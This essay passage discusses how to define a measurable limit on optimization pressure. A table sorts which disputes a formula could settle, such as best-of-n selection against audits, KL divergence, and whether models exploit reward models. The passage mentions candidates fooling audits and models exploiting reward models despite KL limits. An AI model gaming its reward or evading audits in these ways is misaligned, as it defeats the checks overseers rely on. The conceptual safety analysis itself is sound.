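An informal notion is not enough for a proposal to limit optimization pressure, because a limit needs a unit. Even if the people who write the rule all understand the phrase, they have nothing to enforce until they choose a formula. The choice matters, because a developer could get around a limit on the weight given to the reward by rescaling the rewards, or a limit on training steps by taking larger steps.

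### Which disputes a formula could settle

A formula can settle a dispute when people agree on the inputs but disagree about what follows from them. Many disputes about optimization aren't like this.

| Dispute | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| How many candidates a company can choose among before an audit becomes worthless | The bound for best-of-n sampling, if the company knows how often a candidate fools the audit |
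| Whether a small KL divergence always prevents a model from exploiting a reward model | A theorem, which has already shown that it doesn't |
| Which of two training runs moved a model further than its reward required | A calculation of KL divergence and its minimum, if both used the same reward model |
| Whether a missile, a liver or a person is really an optimizer | Agreement on why anyone wants to know, since different purposes need different definitions |
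| Whether a neural network searches for plans | Research on the inside of the network |
| Whether a strongly optimized outcome is good | Argument about values |

In other disputes, a formula can help people see what they disagree about without settling who is right. Suppose two people argue about whether an entrepreneur's success shows great ability. One thinks a typical person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing as well, which gives about 10 bits. The other thinks anyone with the same wealthy parents had a 1 in 4 chance, which gives 2 bits. They can stop arguing about ability and either look for evidence about the children of wealthy parents or decide which comparison they care about. They could have got this far without mathematics if one of them had asked whom the entrepreneur was being compared with.
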